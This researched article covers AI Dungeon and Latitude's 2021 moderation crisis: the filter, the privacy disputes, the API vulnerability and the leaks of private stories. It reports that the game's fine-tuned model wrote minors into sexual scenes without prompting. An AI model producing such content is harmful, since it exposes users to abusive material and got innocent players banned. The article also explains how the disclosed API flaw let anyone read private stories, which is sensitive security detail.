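# Latitude, AI Dungeon and the 2021 content-moderation crisis

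## How AI Dungeon grew from a student project into a GPT-3 product, 2019 to early 2021

AI Dungeon is a text game in which a language model, a program that continues whatever text it receives, writes a story together with the player. In April 2021 OpenAI, the AI company whose models the game used, told Latitude, the game's Utah-based developer, that some players were using the game to generate sexual stories involving children. Latitude switched on a filter (software that blocks or flags text it classifies as prohibited) and said that people would review flagged stories, including private ones. Many players revolted. The dispute was an early public test of whether responsibility for a language model's output lies with the provider, which runs the model and sells access to it, or the deployer, which builds a public product on it.

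### How the game works

The player picks a setting such as fantasy or mystery, or writes an opening scene, and then types any sentence describing what the character does next. The model writes what happens, and the two take turns for as long as the player likes. Each story is called an "adventure" and stays private unless the player publishes it.

Older text adventures relied on a list of commands that their programmers had foreseen and a simulated world that tracked where the characters were and what they carried. The essay *2019*, from 50 Years of Text Games, a history of the genre, explains that AI Dungeon had neither. Its language model generated new text from the text it received. The model had no memory between turns, so each time the game resent the opening scene along with the latest stretch of the story, which *Here Be Dragons*, a short early write-up, puts at ten prompts' worth.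 Nick Walton, who created the game, told Harris (2020), in *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2*, that his code also put the player's input into the second person, trimmed unfinished sentences from the output and tried to suppress repetition. This did not always work, and one early player posted a zombie story that had collapsed into line after line of "You feel strong."

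Players could fix such problems themselves. *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* (Mitchell, 2022) describes a row of buttons under the story: "edit" lets the player rewrite the model's last passage, "undo" removes it, "retry" asks for a different one, and "pin" adds a fact to the text that the model receives. Mitchell, a researcher on interactive narrative, thought the experience much closer to co-writing than to reading or playing. It also makes authorship unclear, since a sentence in an adventure may come from the player or from the model, sometimes after the player has rejected several earlier versions.

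### A hackathon project

Walton studied computer science at Brigham Young University (BYU) in Utah and worked in a deep learning lab there. He had recently started playing Dungeons & Dragons with his brothers. In that game, a human referee called the dungeon master improvises a response to whatever the players try. At a hackathon in March 2019, Walton tried to get a language model to do the referee's job.

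The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text to predict the next word from the words before it. The training set could be that large because nobody had to label the text. At that point OpenAI had held back the largest GPT-2 for fear that people would use it for fake news and spam, so Walton had to use a smaller version with 117 million parameters, the values that training adjusts.

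The first AI Dungeon did not let players type freely. It offered a short list of actions, and the model wrote those too. Walton wrote only the opening sentences and the action verbs by hand, according to Boing Boing's *AI Dungeon offers infinite, baffling adventures created with GPT-2* (2019). The results were mostly incoherent, and a couple of thousand people played. (Walton told Harris that he released it in May 2019; 50 Years of Text Games gives 15 April.)

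In November 2019 OpenAI published the full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. Walton rebuilt the game around it, replaced the menu with a text box and put the new version online on 5 December. In his launch post, AI Dungeon 2 (2019), he promised that players could take any action they could express in language.

Walton had also fine-tuned the model. GPT-2 as OpenAI released it was a base model, which could continue a news report or a recipe as easily as a fantasy story. He trained it further on about 30 megabytes of text, scraped largely from chooseyourstory.com, a site where amateur writers publish branching stories. Fine-tuning repeats the original training procedure, predicting the next word and adjusting the parameters, but on a small set of similar texts, so the model's predictions shift towards texts of that kind. In this case they shifted towards second-person narration, quests and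 short scenes.

The fine-tuning texts came to 30 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the 40 gigabytes GPT-2 was originally trained on, and they changed its writing without erasing what it had learned from the web. Players soon found that a suitable opening would get them an interview with Gandhi. The fine-tuning texts also influenced the adventures. According to 50 Years of Text Games, some chooseyourstory.com writers, already upset to find their scraped stories in a public code repository, later noticed their characters' names appearing suspiciously often in other people's adventures. In 2021 the same texts drew attention because some contained unsafe material.

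### Sudden growth and its cost

Walton first offered the new version through Google Colab, which lets people run code on Google's machines for free. He paid nothing for computing, but every session copied a five-gigabyte model between servers, which cost 30 or 40 cents in bandwidth. A hundred thousand people played in the first week. Walton told Harris that the charges passed $20,000 within a few days, and 50 Years of Text Games puts the final bill at $50,000 for three days. BYU's lab had agreed to pay at first but grew nervous, and Walton took the game offline until volunteers set up a way for players to download the model from one another.

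Walton had planned to graduate and take a job, but instead he founded Latitude with his brother Alan. By the end of December, the game had mobile apps and a page on Patreon, where supporters were paying about $15,000 a month. The company raised $750,000 and hired its first employees before the pandemic, Publishers Weekly reported. It raised a $3.3 million seed round in February 2021. The San Francisco investor NFX led the round, and Album VC and Griffin Gaming Partners joined, according to TechBuzz's *AI Dungeon Maker Latitude Raises $3.3 Million to Create Endless Gaming*.

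The number of players by then is less clear than the press coverage suggests. TechBuzz gave 1.5 million monthly users in that funding story, and more than two million a few months earlier. WIRED found in May 2021 that OpenAI's website listed more than 20,000 players a day. Even if no player ever returned, 20,000 a day makes only 600,000 a month, so at least one of these figures must be inexact or out of date. Any of them would be a large audience for a company with twelve developers.

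### From a downloaded model to a rented one

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and this time OpenAI did not publish the model. On 11 June the company began offering access through an API, which let a customer's software send text to OpenAI's servers and receive a continuation. Customers paid for the service.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this: the API would bring in money, most organisations could not run models of this size anyway, and OpenAI could respond to misuse. A provider can cut off an API customer but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

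Moving to GPT-3 gave Latitude much better stories, but the company then needed OpenAI's continuing permission to offer its best product. The December 2019 game used a model that anyone with a good enough graphics card could keep and run. The GPT-3 versions were "so far beyond that, there's no consumer hardware that can do it", Alan Walton said in TechBuzz's *A Wizard, a Gamer, and a Robot Walk Into A Tavern*.

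That product was Dragon, a GPT-3 model for paying subscribers. Nick Walton wrote on the AI Dungeon blog that the work with OpenAI had taken several weeks and included comparison tests on players and fine-tuning on data from the game. WIRED dates the switch to July 2020, while 50 Years of Text Games dates it to June; the testing period may account for the difference. Dragon cost $10 a month, which left a thin margin. *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, explains that every turn required a fresh run of the model, and a player who spent hours a day in the game could cost Latitude scores of dollars a month in API fees.

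The free model was called Griffin, and accounts differ on what it was. Mitchell, writing in 2022, identifies Griffin with GPT-2 and Dragon with GPT-3. But Walton confirmed on Twitter in the summer of 2020 that the free game had moved to a smaller version of GPT-3, and his account should carry more weight because he ran the system. The confusion is understandable because the game still used GPT-2. In August 2020, Walton warned people who were using AI Dungeon to try out GPT-3 that the first output after any custom prompt came from GPT-2 (nickwalton00, 2020). Latitude also later reused the name Griffin for a different model from another developer, as described on its help page *What is Griffin?*.

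Latitude had used GPT-2 for the first output to stop people from accessing OpenAI's API through the game, bypassing OpenAI's control over who could use GPT-3 for general purposes. This did not restrict what players' stories contained, since GPT-3 generated every later output.

### OpenAI's rules, and an exception

OpenAI did not sell API access to everyone in 2020. Developers had to pass a review before their applications went live. According to Packt's *Going live*, from a handbook for developers, an application counted as live if it served the model's output to more than five people, including colleagues. Developers who skipped the review risked losing access immediately and without warning.

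In the review, OpenAI asked who the end users were, how risky and open-ended the application was, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. It called applications "especially susceptible to misuse" if they let people generate large amounts of text from arbitrary prompts without friction, which fairly describes AI Dungeon. OpenAI listed measures that could make such applications safer, including content filters, active monitoring, limits on length and topic, and keeping a human in the loop. It also said it would cut off applications with too few guardrails against misuse by their users.

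That wording dates from a revision of 18 September 2020, when Dragon had been on sale for about two months. In the summer, OpenAI had answered the same question about misuse by threatening to end access over harassment, deception, spam and similar harms, without mentioning weak guardrails. OpenAI was still working out its rules while one of its best-known customers was already running the kind of application that OpenAI came to consider most in need of limits.

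OpenAI also required most customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but it exempted Latitude, according to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). The article gives no reason for the exemption. OpenAI may have granted it because blocking all profanity and sexual content would have undermined a game whose selling point was that anything could happen. It may also have wanted the game to succeed, since it cited AI Dungeon in its marketing as proof of what the technology could do. The exemption left Latitude, a start-up, to handle the filtering for one of the most open-ended applications of OpenAI's technology.

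### Warnings before April 2021

AI Dungeon produced sexual content from the start. In an early comment on Walton's launch post, a player was astonished that a pornographic story had stayed coherent when every conventional adventure had crashed or looped after a few moves. Many adults came to value the game for this, but other players complained to Latitude that the model introduced sexual themes into ordinary scenes. Within days of the launch, Walton acknowledged on the game's Reddit forum that several people had sent him examples that left them "feeling deeply uncomfortable", and said that filtering technology was on the way.

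The more serious warning came in the game's first months, when players noticed that the model sometimes wrote children into sexual scenarios, and raised the alarm online. By WIRED's account, the problem that OpenAI's monitoring detected in April 2021 had been publicly visible for more than a year. Some players sought out such material, and Latitude banned those it learned of, but bans could not stop the model from producing it for players who had not asked for it.

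Latitude's main moderation tool was "safe mode", which held back model output containing certain words, regardless of meaning. Mitchell lists its settings as strict, moderate and off, and players could switch between having it on and off at will. Some found that it improved the erotic writing, because the model fell back on analogy and euphemism. For a while in 2020, players also noticed a filter that replaced the word "rape" with "respect", but Latitude dropped it.

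In February 2021 Walton discussed the problem with Utah Business, whose reporter had switched off safe mode in a first game and watched a story about a princess saving her kingdom turn graphic. Walton said that Latitude had not expected this. He explained that the developer of an ordinary game starts with nothing and has to program each possibility, while with AI "you start out with everything possible" and must work out how to add constraints. The company was still looking for ways to constrain the model. It did not intend to police what players did in their own stories, but wanted to give people the means to avoid content they did not want to see.

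That was a reasonable answer to the players who had felt uncomfortable, but it did not address cases where the player wanted the content and the provider did not.

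## The April 2021 filter and the players' reaction

### Who acted first

OpenAI and Latitude gave different accounts of how the filter came about. OpenAI told WIRED, in a report published on 7 May 2021, that in April a new monitoring system had found the sexual stories involving children, and that OpenAI had asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude gave its account two years later in *OpenAI and Filters*, an AI Dungeon help page that is largely an apology. According to the page, Latitude learned in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories, and was the one that started the conversation with OpenAI.

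The accounts also conflict on whether the rule was new. Latitude later said that OpenAI had changed its content policy to prohibit this material, a change Latitude agreed with. But Utah Business, writing three weeks after the filter appeared, reported that OpenAI had raised concerns about content that violated its terms of service. Latitude's April 2021 announcement described the material as a violation of Latitude's policies, and its staff had already been banning players for it. Whatever OpenAI changed in its wording, AI Dungeon already prohibited this content before April but had not enforced the ban systematically.

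Both companies may be right about what they noticed. Anyone at Latitude could see published stories through Explore, the game's page for browsing other players' adventures, while OpenAI could monitor the text that passed through its API, including private play. Latitude could have raised the published stories first, and OpenAI could then have found the rest. But evidence from the time favours OpenAI's version of the events of late April. A Latitude spokesperson told WIRED that the company was working on "necessary changes" after OpenAI's recent warning, which suggests that Latitude did not begin the process.

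On the AI Dungeon help page, Latitude acknowledges the pressure and says "the risk of getting shut down was real". It says it had to choose between building its own filters in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked sex and fantasy violence. It built its own.

### 26 to 28 April

Latitude switched the filter on without notice on Monday 26 April. Some players writing adult stories began to get the error "The AI doesn't know what to say" instead of the next passage. The message suggested a fault in the model, and players had to compare notes to work out the cause. According to Utah Business, they soon concluded that the block affected only stories depicting minors or bestiality. Others were already speculating about censorship and privacy.

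On Tuesday 27 April Latitude published a blog post that began "Yesterday, we released a test system", according to the French AI news site ActuIA. Latitude said the test was meant to stop sexual or suggestive content involving minors, child sexual abuse imagery, child sexual exploitation, and fantasy content that sexualised minors or characters who appeared to be minors. The list did not include bestiality. Consensual adult content, violence and profanity would still be allowed. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reported that Latitude also admitted its failure to announce the test had caught even the community's moderators off guard.

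In the most damaging sentence of the same post, Latitude wrote that it reviewed flagged content to improve the model, enforce its policies and comply with the law. It did not say whether this included unpublished stories. The technology site TechSpot reproduced a tweet from Wednesday 28 April in which a player asked, "Does this mean you are reading unshared private stories?"

Latitude explained on its Discord server that a reviewer would stop reading if a story turned out to have been flagged by mistake. If the flag looked correct, staff "may look at the user's other stories" for signs of prohibited use. (Vice reported this explanation within the week but gave no exact date.) A single flagged passage could therefore lead staff to read any of a player's private stories. In February, Nick Walton had said that Latitude did not intend to police what players did in their own stories.

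### Why the filter misfired

Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) describes the first filter as a blocklist, a set of words and phrases that software searches for. Latitude's post referred to a "model" that flagged content, which suggests something more elaborate, but many of the reported errors look like errors a blocklist would make.

The most famous example was the phrase "8-year-old laptop". Readers can see that the age is the laptop's, but a word search only matches a low number next to "year-old" and can't connect that number to the noun after it.

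A word-based filter presumably has to look for signs of youth near signs of sex, because one that blocked every mention of a child would be useless in a storytelling game. Both kinds of sign are common in innocent prose. One player told Vice about a story in which they played a mother. The filter stopped the AI from mentioning her children at all, and blocked scenes in which she left for work and hugged them goodbye. "Kids" is a sign of youth, and a hug may have been enough to count as a sign of sex. The filter flagged the same player's story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after a swear word that also has a sexual meaning. Other errors are harder to explain, such as a flag TechSpot reported on a line that asked about a "stupid" British boy in a green jacket and had nothing sexual in it.

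The filter also missed passages it should have flagged. Players posted screenshots of them, and on 1 May one complained that the AI was still producing the prohibited material. Simply loosening the filter would not have worked, since a shorter word list would have flagged fewer harmless mentions of laptops but let more of the prohibited text through. Latitude's definition was also hard to apply, because whether a scene is "suggestive", or a character "appears to be" a minor, depends on context that may be several paragraphs away.

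### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a much better filter would have flagged mostly innocent inputs if few inputs broke the rule. Suppose that players send 100,000 inputs, of which 100 break the rule. A filter that catches 95% of those 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,900 would flag 95 inputs correctly and 1,998 wrongly. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of Latitude's filter.

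| | Breaks the rule | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,093 flags, 95 are correct, or about 4.5%. The filter flags roughly 21 permitted inputs for every prohibited one it catches, because permitted inputs are so much more common that 2% of them far outnumber 95% of the prohibited ones. For even half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag at most 95 of the 99,900 permitted inputs, or about one in a thousand.

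This may be why observers disagreed about how bad the filter was. Screen Rant (2021) found in June that the system worked for the most part and that false flags seemed to be the exception. In the example, the filter wrongly flags only 2% of permitted inputs, but these make up more than 95% of all flags, which is the figure that matters to a player who has just been flagged.

If every flag led automatically to a ban, nearly all the bans would fall on people who had done nothing wrong. Latitude did use automatic bans at first, and it concedes on the AI Dungeon help page that some were mistaken. Waiting for several flags before banning anyone would help less than one might expect. At a 2% error rate, a player who sends 50 permitted inputs has about a 64% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent, but they probably aren't. A faulty rule will repeatedly flag someone writing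 about a family and may never flag someone writing about space pirates, so repeated flags could just mean that a story has children in it.

A person could catch false flags by checking every flag before the company acts on it, but this means reading private text. In the example, someone has to read 2,093 passages to find the 95 that were flagged correctly. They often have to read the surrounding story too, because the flagged words alone may not show whether there was a violation. Latitude had about 20 employees, and the 20,000 daily players that OpenAI advertised would have produced the example's 100,000 inputs every day if each had sent only five.

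Walton told Vice that human moderators looked at stories only in the "very few cases" that violated the terms of service. But a reviewer has to look at a story to know whether it violates the terms. Walton implied as much when he added that a developer reviewed such cases to check that the automated systems were accurate.

In April 2021, Latitude said it used human review to improve the model, enforce its policies and comply with the law. In 2023 it added that it had to moderate stories by hand to remain compliant with OpenAI. If so, players were blaming Latitude for a practice that OpenAI required, and Latitude had not told them about the requirement.

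### What players objected to

The players who spoke to reporters objected to how Latitude was removing the prohibited content, and few defended the content itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told WIRED, "Content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one." That was true of the decision to ban sexual stories about children, but his statement did not address the harder questions of whether to ban people automatically because of a word search or to read their other stories.

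Walton quickly acknowledged to Vice that the filter had flagged the family scenes and the ballerina story in error. He said Latitude was working on improvements and on a way for users to report false positives.

Players' objections about privacy were harder to settle because better software would not have resolved them. A player known as Mimi, who claimed to have written more than a million words with the AI, told WIRED that the community felt betrayed that Latitude would read "private fictional literary content". Mimi and others accepted that Latitude could police what people published, but they had assumed that unpublished adventures were more like a private notebook. Latitude said at the time that reviewers opened a story only after it was flagged and stopped reading if the flag was wrong, though they might go on to read the player's other stories if the flag looked correct. It later agreed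 that manual moderation invaded players' privacy and ended the practice in August 2021.

Some players worried less about the ban on underage content than about how Latitude might expand it. On the day the filter appeared, a Discord user called Wolfe wrote that almost everyone might accept the ban, but that it was hard to invest in a product whose enforcement would be "increasingly and arbitrarily expanded over time". Latitude responded in its blog post by promising to keep supporting other adult content.

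Latitude could not guarantee that promise alone. By 7 May an OpenAI spokesperson had told WIRED that Latitude must now use OpenAI's filtering technology, which ended an exemption dating from 2020. Latitude says it had turned down that option as too restrictive for an adventure game. The requirement did take effect in some form. In an August post quoted by Techdirt, Latitude referred to players being blocked when their input triggered OpenAI's filter, and to "broader filters that go beyond Latitude's content policies". Wolfe's prediction came true within four months, although the wider restrictions came from OpenAI's filter and not from a change of mind at Latitude.

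Other players had been using the game to work through painful or private subjects. One man told Vice that he explored sexual fantasies there that his wife did not share, instead of being unfaithful. Another player used it to deal with having experienced sexual assault as a child, and valued being able to pause or edit a scene. Even a perfectly accurate filter might have stopped that second player, because Latitude had defined the banned content by subject and made no exception for a survivor's account. Walton replied in general terms that every technology company was dealing with the tension between user freedom and community safety, and that Latitude was confident it would come through stronger. The survivor did not feel that the changes had been made to protect people like them, and compared the experience to learning that there had been "a hidden camera in the bedroom all along". A security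 flaw that exposed players' stories was reported that same week, which made the comparison seem less exaggerated.

The anger spread well beyond the players whom reporters interviewed. Utah Business reported that three weeks after the filter appeared, the game's Google Play rating, once as high as 4.8 out of 5, had fallen to 2.6 and was still dropping. Players were deliberately lowering it, so it was a better measure of how many were furious than of how well the game worked. Discussion on the unofficial AI Dungeon Discord server grew so heavy that its volunteer moderators effectively shut it down to get some sleep.

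After its blog post, Latitude posted on Discord and answered questions from two magazines, but it did not resolve the community's complaints. Utah Business also reported that the company had been silent since the blog post, which slightly overstates it. Latitude may not have been free to say more. In *Taskup Data Incident*, a later AI Dungeon help page about a leak that May, it says that OpenAI had to approve all its communications at the time.

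### Bans for text that players had not written

Prohibited text in a story often came from the AI, although the filter and the bans were based on the assumption that it came from the player. Screen Rant reported that, before the filter, players had seen the AI make harmless scenes with child characters sexual without prompting, and that some blamed the human-written stories on which the developers had trained it.

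Latitude later admitted on the AI Dungeon help page that community members had found unsafe material in its fine-tuning texts, and that it should have screened the data before using it. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, but that model still produced unsafe content. Latitude says it then found that the base model, which OpenAI controlled, also contained unsafe data.

The admission about the fine-tuning texts is more credible than the claim about the base model, because Latitude had chosen those texts, could inspect them, and had nothing to gain from admitting what they contained. The claim about OpenAI's model shifts part of the blame to a former partner, and Latitude does not explain how it examined training data that it did not control. The claim is still plausible, since OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on billions of words from the web. Suchin Gururangan of the University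 of Washington told WIRED about a study in which researchers gave five language models, including OpenAI's, openings taken from web text and found that all five could produce toxic continuations.

Players reported sexual scenes involving children in AI Dungeon's first months, when it still ran on GPT-2. Techdirt dates the content problems to the arrival of GPT-3, but GPT-3 cannot be the whole explanation. The fine-tuning texts, which Walton had first used with GPT-2, are a better explanation for the earlier reports.

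The game's design made matters worse because the recent story it sent back to the model each turn included passages the model had written. A player could type an ordinary sentence, receive a prohibited one from a model that two companies had trained, and be banned for it. An anonymous commenter under Techdirt's case study complained that players were automatically banned for submitting the AI's own text back to it. This one person's account is unverified, but it fits the way the game worked, and Latitude itself says that some players lost their accounts over content they did not write.

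### How US law treats such text

One complaint on Twitter was that the filter would not protect any real person. American law makes a related distinction, since the federal definition of "child pornography", as published by GovInfo, covers visual depictions and not stories made only of words.

A text story can be illegal if it is obscene. In *United States v. Arthur* (2022), Judge Stephen Higginson, writing for a federal appeals court, upheld convictions over text stories on a paid website, including five that the site's operator had not written. To count as obscene, a work taken as a whole must appeal to prurient interest by community standards, depict sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Courts have to apply this test to each work individually, and a filter based on a word list cannot do that.

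In August 2026 another federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protected a man's possession at home of obscene AI-generated images that showed no real child, according to Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). He still faced charges of producing and distributing them. Neither court had to rule on a private story written with the help of a company's model and stored on its servers. OpenAI and Latitude could ban such content either way, because the First Amendment restricts the government rather than private companies.

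## Two exposures of private stories, April and May 2021

Outsiders obtained players' private adventures in two unrelated incidents that spring. In April a player discovered that Latitude's servers would return anyone's stories on request. The player could have read nearly all of them and downloaded several hundred thousand, but published none. In May a contractor whom Latitude had never hired, and who had only a sample of the stories, posted about 100 excerpts on 4chan, an anonymous message board. According to Latitude's help page *2021 API Vulnerability*, people often mistake the two for a single incident.

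### A vote that returned the whole story

The player, who went by AetherDevSecOps, was a site reliability engineer who had helped write the AI Dungeon Discord bot. On 28 April, the same week the filter appeared, they published the *AI Dungeon Public Disclosure Vulnerability Report* (2021) on the code-sharing site GitHub.

The flaw was in Latitude's API, which players' apps used to send requests to the company's servers. When a player voted for a story, the app sent the story's number and needed little more than the new vote count in reply. But the sender could request other details, including the title, the author's username and the full text, and the server did not check whether the story was private. Anyone who knew how to write such a request could therefore read a stranger's unpublished adventure, even without casting a vote, because a request marked "novote" also worked.

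They did need the story's number, but Latitude numbered adventures in sequence, so they could start at 1 and count up. AetherDevSecOps thought this was by far the biggest mistake. If Latitude had used only long random identifiers, an outsider would have needed a second flaw to find the private stories.

AetherDevSecOps could send about 1,000 requests a minute. No ordinary player votes on 1,000 stories a minute, but Latitude had no effective limit on the rate and no alarm to alert a developer. The report puts the total at roughly 50 million adventures. At one adventure per request, reading them all would have taken

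50,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 50,000 minutes, or about 35 days.

(Elsewhere the report gives 72.5 million as the highest adventure number, without explaining the difference. Trying every number up to that would take about 50 days.)

AetherDevSecOps suggested a limit of 500 votes an hour, so that one machine would need more than eleven years to finish the attack. An attacker who rented a hundred machines could still finish in about six weeks, so AetherDevSecOps also wanted an alarm to page a developer when voting traffic jumped to a hundred times its normal level.

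The functions for saving stories, commenting and sending feedback had similar flaws, and Latitude switched them off along with voting. That week, while players were angry about false positives, the feedback they submitted through the site did not reach Latitude, and the site showed no sign of the failure.

### What the 188,000 adventures can show

AetherDevSecOps downloaded all 343,000 adventures that players had created from 15 to 18 April. These contained 12 million actions, or turns by the player or the AI. To study what players typed, AetherDevSecOps discarded the AI's text, the opening prompts, multiplayer games and copied adventures, and kept no more than five adventures per user. This left 188,000 adventures and 3.9 million player inputs, about 21 per adventure.

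They published a list of sentence fragments with the number of adventures in which each appeared. "You summon a demon", for example, appeared in 129. To protect individual players, they left out any fragment found in fewer than ten adventures. They said they had deleted the stories.

They also checked the inputs against two word lists. One contained words that AetherDevSecOps believed people only ever use sexually, and a single such word anywhere in a player's inputs marked the whole adventure as explicit. The other contained words that are not safe for work (NSFW) but can have a non-sexual meaning. This method classed 59,100 adventures (31.4%) as explicit and 87,300 (46.3%), including the explicit ones, as NSFW.

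AetherDevSecOps called these percentages lower bounds because the lists were incomplete. They missed euphemisms and any sexual passage that the AI wrote and the player never echoed. But word lists also flag stories they shouldn't, as players were then discovering with Latitude's filter. The 28,200 adventures that account for the difference between the two figures were included only because they contained ambiguous words. A single swear word in a story about a twisted ankle could have been enough. The 31.4% figure is more reliable, though it could also be too high or too low.

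Vice reported that the analysis showed "roughly half of the game's content is porn", a figure that counts every adventure containing even one ambiguous word as pornography. Later, the same article correctly puts the explicit share at about a third. WIRED was more careful, writing that 31% of the sample contained words suggesting that the stories were sexually explicit.

AetherDevSecOps made a different mistake in writing that "almost half of the userbase" was involved with NSFW stories. The analysis counted adventures, and one player can write several. The published totals are consistent with any share from about 15% to 100% of the players in the sample having written a marked story. The share would be about 15% if 17,460 people wrote the 87,300 marked adventures, at the maximum of five each, and each of the other 100,700 came from a different player who wrote nothing else. It would be 100%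 if 87,300 people wrote one marked story each and also wrote all the unmarked ones. The totals also cover only people who started an adventure in those four days.

The figures also do not show how much of the content involved minors. The lists covered sexual language but not the characters' ages, so the results neither support nor weaken OpenAI's complaint to Latitude. Latitude could have given better figures, but it declined to tell WIRED how many adventures contained any sexual content.

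The analysis does show that a great many of the exposed stories were ones their writers would not want strangers to see. AetherDevSecOps compared the danger to that of a break-in at an adult website, with the same risk of blackmail. They used the figures to argue against Latitude's new policy of having staff read flagged private stories, and admitted that this was ironic in a report about a data breach. A few test adventures would have been enough to prove that the flaw existed, but AetherDevSecOps spent hours downloading other people's adventures.

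### Where Latitude's account differs

Latitude agrees that the flaw existed and that AetherDevSecOps reported it, but says AetherDevSecOps accessed its systems between 15 and 19 April. AetherDevSecOps says they found the flaw on 18 April, collected the data over a few hours that ran into the 19th, and told the developers that day. Latitude's dates match the period when players created the downloaded adventures, so it probably mistook those dates for the dates of access. The 424,000 requests that AetherDevSecOps counted would take about seven hours at 1,000 a minute, which also fits their account.

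AetherDevSecOps also says they had found "this exact vulnerability" once before, and that Latitude had fixed it after their first report. They are the only source for this claim, and Latitude's help page doesn't mention an earlier report. A partial fix is plausible, though, because half a dozen functions shared the weakness and a developer could have repaired one and overlooked the rest.

If the claim is true, it also weakens Latitude's assurance that, to its knowledge, only AetherDevSecOps used the flaw to access data. Stories dating back to December 2019 were open to anyone who found the flaw, and Latitude had no alarm that would have detected earlier access. Latitude does not explain how it ruled out such access.

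Latitude admits that it took too long to tell players about the flaw, and says that AetherDevSecOps went public as a result. This is doubtful, because AetherDevSecOps published nine days after reporting the flaw and gave a different reason. They said an earlier private report had not kept the flaw from coming back, so this time they wanted players to know too, as "leverage" over the company.

Latitude itself did not notify players until nearly six months after the breach, Gizmodo Australia reported. The company said that AetherDevSecOps had obtained usernames, unpublished stories, titles and multiplayer invite codes, but no passwords or email addresses. It said it had needed time to work out which users the data related to, and had brought in outside specialists. That may explain why it took months to email the people affected, but not why Latitude could not issue a general warning in April,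 when the details were already public on GitHub.

### From OpenAI to a contractor at Taskup

Latitude learned of the second exposure on 27 May 2021, about a month after the GitHub report. It traced the 4chan excerpts to a company called Taskup, which it had never used, and asked OpenAI whether it knew the name. The AI Dungeon help page on the leak includes Latitude's account of OpenAI's answer.

Latitude sent players' text to OpenAI because GPT-3 ran there. OpenAI was trying to get better at detecting written sexual content involving children, so it sent samples, including some from AI Dungeon, to an outside vendor for human labelling. The vendor used Taskup, and one contractor employed by Taskup posted parts of the stories. Latitude says OpenAI shared this material without Latitude's knowledge or permission. OpenAI told Latitude that it had stopped sending samples to the vendor.

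People who do this kind of labelling tend to see the most sensitive text. A classifier (software that sorts text into categories) learns from examples that people have already sorted, and because prohibited inputs are rare, a random sample contains few useful examples. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI later handled this problem with active learning, in which the partly trained classifier helps choose the texts that people label next. It is not known how OpenAI chose samples in 2021, but if it was already using a similar method, the contractor would have seen far more sexual material than a random selection of adventures contains.

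The April dispute had been about Latitude's own staff reading players' private stories. By Latitude's account, it did not know about the labellers and so could not have warned players about them.

The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify one player, but nobody ever released it. Latitude asked players for no personal details except an email address, and it believes this player may have typed real names and places into an adventure. If so, removing usernames from the samples before sending them out would not have protected the player's identity.

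Latitude does not name the labelling vendor. Sama, OpenAI's best-known labelling contractor from this period, started about six months too late to be the source of these excerpts. Its workers in Nairobi, who reported psychological trauma from reading graphic text, began that work in November 2021, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 450*.

### Why Latitude waited again

Latitude did not tell players promptly about this leak either, and it gives two reasons. Its lawyers advised it to say nothing publicly until it had reported the leak in every jurisdiction covered by the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Latitude now calls that advice unnecessary and says it no longer works with those lawyers. Latitude also says that OpenAI had to approve all of its communications at the time, and that approval took longer than Latitude would have liked.

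This put OpenAI in an awkward position, because the leak had come from its own labelling operation and it had a say in when the people affected would hear about it. Latitude does not accuse OpenAI of refusing permission or changing the wording. It also does not say how much each cause delayed the notice, so the lawyers may account for most of the delay. Latitude does not mention OpenAI's approval when it explains why it was slow to give notice of the API flaw, although a rule covering all communications would presumably have applied to that notice too.

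OpenAI does not appear to have published its own account of the Taskup leak, so the account of how the excerpts got from OpenAI to 4chan comes from Latitude, which had an interest in showing that others were at fault. Still, Latitude's account is specific, and in it the company blames itself for the late disclosure.

OpenAI was more open about a later exposure at a supplier. When data leaked in November 2025 from Mixpanel, an analytics company it used, OpenAI published a notice listing what the data might include, such as names, email addresses and approximate locations. That leak affected users of OpenAI's own developer platform, whereas the people affected in 2021 were Latitude's customers, and OpenAI may have thought Latitude should tell them.

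### The August 2022 breach

Latitude had another breach on 15 August 2022, and this time it told players the same night. Intruders got into its online file storage and changed images on the game's landing page. According to Latitude's *Unauthorized Access of S3 Buckets on August 15, 2022*, the alert reached staff at 9:50 pm, and they immediately posted on Discord and Reddit that someone had accessed data. Within 30 minutes, staff fixed the vulnerability and replaced the system's credentials. Walton later answered players' questions on Discord.

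Latitude cites this as proof that it had changed how it communicates. The comparison is a little generous, because Latitude could hardly have kept the intrusion quiet. The intruders had altered a public web page, and several players had messaged the company about it before staff saw the alert. Its next disclosure is better evidence of change. After investigating further, Latitude disclosed that the intruders had also opened a backup file of text sent to and from the AI, which players could not have discovered themselves.

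The evidence suggested that only 54 minutes of requests from 13 December 2021 were exposed. They contained players' inputs, the model's outputs and user IDs that Latitude describes as anonymous. Latitude said it would email everyone whose data might be involved, so it must have been able to match those IDs to accounts. It contacted the intruders, who apologised and said they had deleted the data. Latitude's logs matched their account of what they had accessed.

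Players mostly wanted to know why Latitude had kept the text at all. Latitude deleted the backup logs and stopped storing such requests unless a player agreed.

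## What Latitude, its rivals and OpenAI did afterwards, August 2021 to 2026

### The August 2021 agreement

In August 2021 Latitude stopped having people read private stories. Until then, the game had refused to continue a story when a player's text triggered OpenAI's filter. Under a new agreement with OpenAI, which Techdirt quotes, Latitude sent such text to its own language models instead.

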